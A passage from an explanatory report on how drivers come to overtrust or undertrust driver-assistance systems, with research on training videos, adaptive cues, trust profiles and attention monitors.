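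But trust probably played a part too. Shanahan said afterwards that at 20 miles an hour on Autopilot, "I honestly have zero worries". A Level 2 car needs supervision at any speed, so he would have been relying on Autopilot too much even if it had been on. In that case he might well have got home unhurt, and nobody would have heard about it. Crash reports leave out drivers who trust their cars too much but have not yet crashed, as well as those who trust them too little to switch the system on.

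In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a survey of about 600 regular users of Level 2 systems. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three systems require the driver to pay attention, so the drivers who said this trusted their systems too much despite using them regularly. The survey can't show whether use caused this excess trust, since people who buy a hands-free car may have been more trusting to begin with.

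Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty per cent named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two thirds thought that advertising overstated what the systems can do. A brake manufacturer paid for the poll, which recorded specialists' opinions and did not measure drivers directly.

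### Tesla's new name in Europe

In October 2026, Tesla stopped calling its system "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. Carscoops' *Tesla Drops 'Full Self-Driving' Name For 'Assisted Driving' In Europe* reports that the new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", now appears on the websites and in the online owner's manuals in several countries. The American website still used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

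Safety regulators in several European countries had called the old name misleading. The Dutch regulator approved the system in April 2026 but stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". California's Department of Motor Vehicles had threatened in 2025 to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing, but backed down after the company took steps that included phasing out the name "Autopilot". Tesla had added "(Supervised)" to the system's name and repeatedly warned customers that it did not replace a driver. But the company had also reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and called the system "a guardian angel", which could easily suggest otherwise.

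Tesla changed the name while seeking approval for the whole European Union. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) says member states may vote on 15 December. France intends to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants safety-related changes first. In July, Reuters reported that a Swedish authority had recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits.

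If the new name has an effect, it should be mainly on people who haven't driven the car yet, as the American motorway experiment with two names suggests. Someone who has used the system for a year already has an opinion based on what it did. The new name also doesn't correct what European buyers have learned from American videos. The Dutch regulator described the version it approved as more restrictive than the American one, so those videos show a different system from the one Europeans can buy.

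### When an update makes experience out of date

A software change can suddenly make an owner's experience with a car misleading. Volvo's 2016 Pilot Assist could not detect pedestrians, cyclists or animals, but the 2017 XC90's version could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues note that Mercedes added pedestrian and animal recognition for its 2017 models, and that Tesla significantly improved pedestrian detection with a software update. A driver who had correctly learned not to rely on the older Volvo near cyclists would undertrust the newer one if she assumed the two were alike.

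The counting model shows why long experience can make this worse. After 120 stretches of worn paint, Ruth's trust was 0.81, in a car that handled 80 per cent of them. Suppose an update changes the share the car can handle, nobody tells her, and she keeps counting every stretch equally. A new driver with no strong opinion (α = 5, β = 5) starts using the updated car on the same day.

| Car after the update | Ruth's trust after 20 more stretches | New driver's trust after 20 stretches |
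|---|---|---|
| Handles 95 per cent | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Handles 60 per cent | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Ruth's trust is nearly the same whether the update made the car much better or much worse. Her accurate record of the old software slows her adjustment, because those 120 stretches outweigh the 20 with the new software. The newcomer, who has far less experience, judges the worse car much more accurately.

A real driver might notice that the car feels different and pay closer attention. But she is more likely to notice a change in how it steers than a change in what it can detect, since she may drive for months before an encounter with a cyclist, for example, reveals the second kind. Changes that regulators require can also make learned trust outdated. If Tesla changed how its system behaves to win approval and sent the new software to cars already on the road, owners in countries that had approved the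 system earlier would have spent months learning about a version their cars no longer used.

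## Correcting trust that was wrong before the drive

Like Ruth and Tom, owners who judge new software by the old version start the drive with trust that doesn't fit the car. An intervention can address what drivers believe before they set off, what they notice during the drive, or how they act regardless of what they believe. Ruth should rely on the car less in some situations and Tom should rely on it more, so a warning that helps her may make his problem worse.

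Ruth's mistake may be more serious than Tom's because she risks a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) found little sign in crash and insurance data that Level 2 systems prevent crashes, and its president compared them to heated seats. If they don't prevent crashes, Tom mostly gives up comfort by leaving a Level 2 system off, though the Corolla study suggests that he may also follow other cars more closely.

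### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Most training for drivers lists what the system can't do. In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) compared this approach with training on the driver's responsibility. One video covered many situations in which cruise control and lane keeping can fail. The other used two examples to show what happens when the driver is and isn't watching the road.

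About 60 people each saw one of the videos online. They watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it and at least four weeks later. Each time, they said what they would do if they were using the systems and rated their trust. In half of the clips, the driver would have needed to take over.

A video could help people tell the clips apart, or it could just make them keener to take over in all of them. DeGuzman used signal detection theory to separate these effects. If *H* is the share of clips needing a takeover in which a viewer would take over, and *F* is the share of the other clips in which she would, then

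sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

bias = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose Ruth would take over in five of the eight clips that need it and one of the eight that don't. After a video full of failures, the numbers are seven and three. She now misses one hazard instead of three, but her sensitivity is 1.47 both times. Her bias has moved from 0.42 to −0.42, so she has become more cautious without getting better at judging where caution is needed.

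In the study, people who had never used such systems got better at telling the clips apart after watching either video, and the improvement lasted until the follow-up. Experienced users did not detectably improve. Immediately after training, the limits group was more inclined than the responsibility group to take over whether or not they needed to (p = .007), but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

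After both videos, trust fell in the clips where the systems would struggle, as it should. It also fell in the clips they could handle, which is the wrong direction for Tom. The limits group trusted the systems less in the easier clips (p = .01), and DeGuzman suggests that the long list of limits may be why. But that comparison averages all three viewings, including the one before training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

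In interviews after the video about the systems' limits, two newcomers said they would not use the systems at all. One complained of "too many negative possibilities". Two others said that knowing where the systems failed would make them feel freer to do other things when those limits didn't apply.

DeGuzman then tested 40 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Every driver had an attention monitor that showed a warning after three seconds of looking away and beeped after four. One group had no training, and the others watched versions of the two videos. Before any sign of trouble appeared on the road, the responsibility group made 75 per cent fewer glances of three seconds or more at a side task than the untrained group, and 65 per cent fewer than the limits group.

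The responsibility group also took over sooner than the limits group. It is less clear whether it took over sooner than the untrained group. The thesis reports that it did (p = .04), but in the abstract of the journal article on the same experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), DeGuzman describes the responsibility group and the untrained drivers as the faster groups. Neither video detectably changed how close drivers came to the vehicle ahead, so the better monitoring did not clearly give them more room.

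Trust ratings after the drives did not differ detectably between the groups, but with 13 or 14 people in each, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The responsibility video may have worked without changing anyone's opinion of the car. Ruth can still think highly of the car while accepting that watching the road is her job. The video doesn't give Tom a long list of failures to worry about, but it also gives him little reason to trust the car more. DeGuzman cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which drivers who learned about both limits and responsibilities used and trusted cruise control more than drivers who learned only about limits.

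### Reminding drivers of limits they haven't met

Drivers forget limits that they never encounter. In DeGuzman's follow-up, only three of the 25 participants who had used the systems since training reported encountering a limit. Periodic reminders could help drivers remember the limits, and several experienced users valued the videos as reminders. DeGuzman recommends ongoing reminders but did not test any.

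Drivers would lose patience with reminders chosen at random. If the car recorded the situations each driver had met, it could skip the worn road markings that Ruth saw last week and remind her about stationary lorries, which she hasn't met in a year. It could also give a reminder after a software update.

Drivers may treat a reminder as new evidence and end up trusting the car too little. In the counting model, Tom's trust after 120 stretches of worn paint was 0.75, in a car that handled 80 per cent of them. If he counts each of 12 monthly reminders as another failure, his trust drops to 0.68, although the car is no worse. Ruth's drops from 0.81 to 0.74, so she too ends up trusting the car less than she should. A reminder that also covered what the car does well might avoid this.

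### A cue that depends on what the driver does

Tom would not get a warning that appears only when someone relies on the system too much. Okamura and Yamada designed their method to work this way, but they tested it on the pothole inspections by drone described earlier, not on driving.

The method does not ask people how much they trust the system. It infers this from whether they hand over the task, and then compares that choice with two estimates: the system's chance of success and the person's own. In the experiment, it worked as follows:

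1. At each checkpoint, the software recorded whether the person chose the drone's automatic inspection or inspected the image by hand.
2. It checked whether a person would be more accurate than the drone in the current weather.
3. If she chose the drone when she would have done better by hand, it flagged the checkpoint.
4. If it had also flagged at least one of the previous two checkpoints, it showed a cue just after she made her choice.

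Suppose a car used the same rule on worn lane markings in heavy rain. If Ruth let the car drive on the first stretch, took the wheel on the second and let the car drive again on the third, the cue would appear on the third.

Everyone inspected six checkpoints in good weather before a storm made the drone much less reliable. The experimenters compared four cues with no cue.

| Cue | Inspections by hand, good weather | Inspections by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
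|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Every group that received cues switched towards manual inspection in the storm, but only the written message led to significantly more manual inspection than no cue. The differences in correct results could be due to chance (p = .18). The analysis excludes 78 of the 194 participants because they strayed off the route and ran out of time.

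Even with the written message, participants left more than a third of inspections to a drone that was right half the time, although people who inspected by hand in the storm were right nearly nine times in ten. Some participants may have known the drone was less accurate but chosen it because it was faster. Okamura and Yamada suggest adjusting the rule for people who have another reason to avoid the manual task. For drivers, such reasons would include wanting to finish an email.

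The message read, "This choice might not be a good idea." People could follow that advice without changing their opinion of the drone, and nobody asked them for their opinion. The experiment therefore shows that a well-worded cue can change reliance, but not that it corrects trust.

The method would be harder to use in a car. At Level 2, the driver has to supervise even when the car steers better than she does, so the rule would have to track whether she is watching as well as who is steering. The rule would also need a good estimate of the car's reliability at that moment. No cue would appear before failures that the car's software doesn't predict, and those are the most dangerous.

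Okamura and Yamada define, but did not test, a matching rule for undertrust, which applies when someone does a task by hand that the system would do better. On the road, a mistaken cue to let go could do more harm than a mistaken warning to take over, because Tom may crash, while Ruth would just steer for a minute without needing to. It might be safer to show Tom afterwards that the car had planned the same path through the worn paint as he took, which would give him the evidence he misses by grabbing the wheel.

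### What the car would need to know about the driver

Such a system would work better if it could estimate how much a driver trusted it. Few researchers have studied corrections that adapt to the driver and the situation, according to Stocker's (2022) review in *Driver Trust in Automated Driving Systems*. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues have tried to estimate trust during the drive by combining where drivers look, how they use the system and how well they do at a side task, an approach Stocker considers promising. But these measures might overestimate the trust of a bored driver who is good at the side task.

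Another approach is to sort drivers into types. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) did this in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*. They had 70 students rate their trust every 25 seconds in a simulated Level 3 car, which gave false alarms or missed hazards for some of the students. They also measured dispositional trust, initial learned trust, personality and emotions, then used a clustering program to divide the students into three groups. The table gives each group's average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

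| Profile | Students | Dispositional trust | Initial learned trust | Trust during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The students who started with the most trust became oscillators, whose trust rose or fell with the latest event, rather than believers. A car that measured only prior trust would therefore misidentify the drivers whose trust would be highest on the road.

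A statistical model assigned students to the right profile 89 per cent of the time, but the researchers had made the profiles from the same measurements the model used, including trust during the drive and whether the car made errors. Some students may have become disbelievers because their car made errors. The result therefore does not show that a car could identify a new driver's profile before she had driven it.

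Even if the system could measure a driver's level of trust, it would also need information on how firm that trust was and where it came from. If Tom's distrust comes from a video of a parked lorry, showing him that the car copes with worn paint does not address his concern.

The car must also identify the driver, because Ruth and Tom borrow the same one. Subaru's DriverFocus already does this, using a camera to recognise registered drivers, and then adjusts the seat and mirrors for them. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) found in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* that 86 per cent of the owners they surveyed had set up a profile, and that 81 per cent of those said the car recognised them most or all of the time.

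### Making drivers pay attention whatever they believe

DriverFocus uses its camera mainly to detect distracted or drowsy drivers, and a monitor like this doesn't need any information about trust. DriverFocus beeps at a driver who looks away for too long, whether she trusts the car, distrusts it or is driving it entirely by hand.

The best evidence on how drivers adapt to attention reminders comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It followed 14 people new to Level 2 automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. When Autopilot's sensor detected no turning force on the wheel, the car showed a silent visual alert. If the driver did not respond, the car added beeps, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

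Over the month, alerts that went beyond the silent stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while those that ended at the silent stage rose from 262 to 331. From the first week to the fourth, the share of time drivers had their hands off the wheel around these silent alerts rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from the road rose by 9 points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore an alert before it escalated.

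So reminders would probably limit Ruth's longest lapses without making her attentive in between. The researchers studied behaviour only in the seconds around each alert, so they can't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. They also did not measure trust. Drivers may have let go of the wheel more because they had learned when the alerts came, because they had come to trust Autopilot, or both.

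Four drivers ignored even the later warnings and accounted for all 16 lockouts, 12 of them by one driver. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, which suggests that losing the system changed these drivers' behavior in a way that beeping had not.

Tom would find the reminders irritating. The sensor registered turning force, not touch, so where the video showed drivers' hands, at least one was already on the wheel before 52 per cent of the silent alerts. A wary driver with a light grip could get an alert while doing almost exactly what is required. Like the unreliable warning lights in the study by Manchon and colleagues, such alerts might also leave him unsure what the car has detected.

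A camera avoids that mistake but introduces others. Of the Subaru owners who had received an alert when they felt they were not distracted, 52 per cent said they had been changing lanes. Most owners still liked the system. It was on most or all of the time for 87 per cent of them, and 63 per cent of its users agreed that it helped them avoid distraction. Those who had switched it off in their profiles most often gave too many alerts as the reason, and Cox and colleagues point out that drivers who get many alerts probably need the system most. Only 1.7 per cent of the owners invited completed the survey, so these figures may make the system look better than it is.

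The timing of alerts and interventions also matters. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one system began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds, while seven others had not combined two kinds of alert by 15 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels half a kilometre in 15 seconds.

Changing how the steering works may suit both drivers better than adding another alert. Some Level 2 systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of such cars were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers are self-reported, and people who like to steer may choose such cars. But the design gives Ruth a reason to keep hold of the wheel, and it lets Tom correct a wobble and still see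 what the car does next.

### Whose trust the researchers knew

A remedy that works on average could still fail for the drivers who need it. Researchers can check this only if they know what drivers thought of the system before the remedy, and most researchers did not know this.

| Study | Remedy | What researchers knew about earlier trust |
|---|---|---|
| DeGuzman, online | Limits or responsibility video | Trust in each of 16 clips before training |
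| DeGuzman, simulator | The same, with an attention monitor | Nothing, since they first measured trust after training |
| Okamura and Yamada | Cues during overtrust | Everyone had just seen the drone work well, but nobody rated their trust |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | None | Dispositional and initial learned trust |
| Mueller and colleagues | Attention reminders and lockouts | Only that drivers were new to Level 2 |
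| Cox and colleagues | Camera-based alerts | Nothing |

None of these studies compared how overtrusting and undertrusting people responded to the same remedy. A reanalysis of DeGuzman's online study could approximate that comparison without new participants. Before training, people overtrusted the systems if they gave high ratings in clips that needed a takeover, and undertrusted them if they gave low ratings in clips the systems could handle. The reanalysis could test whether each video moved both groups in the right direction. It would have to allow for regression to the mean, perhaps by using half of the clips to group people and the other half to measure the change.
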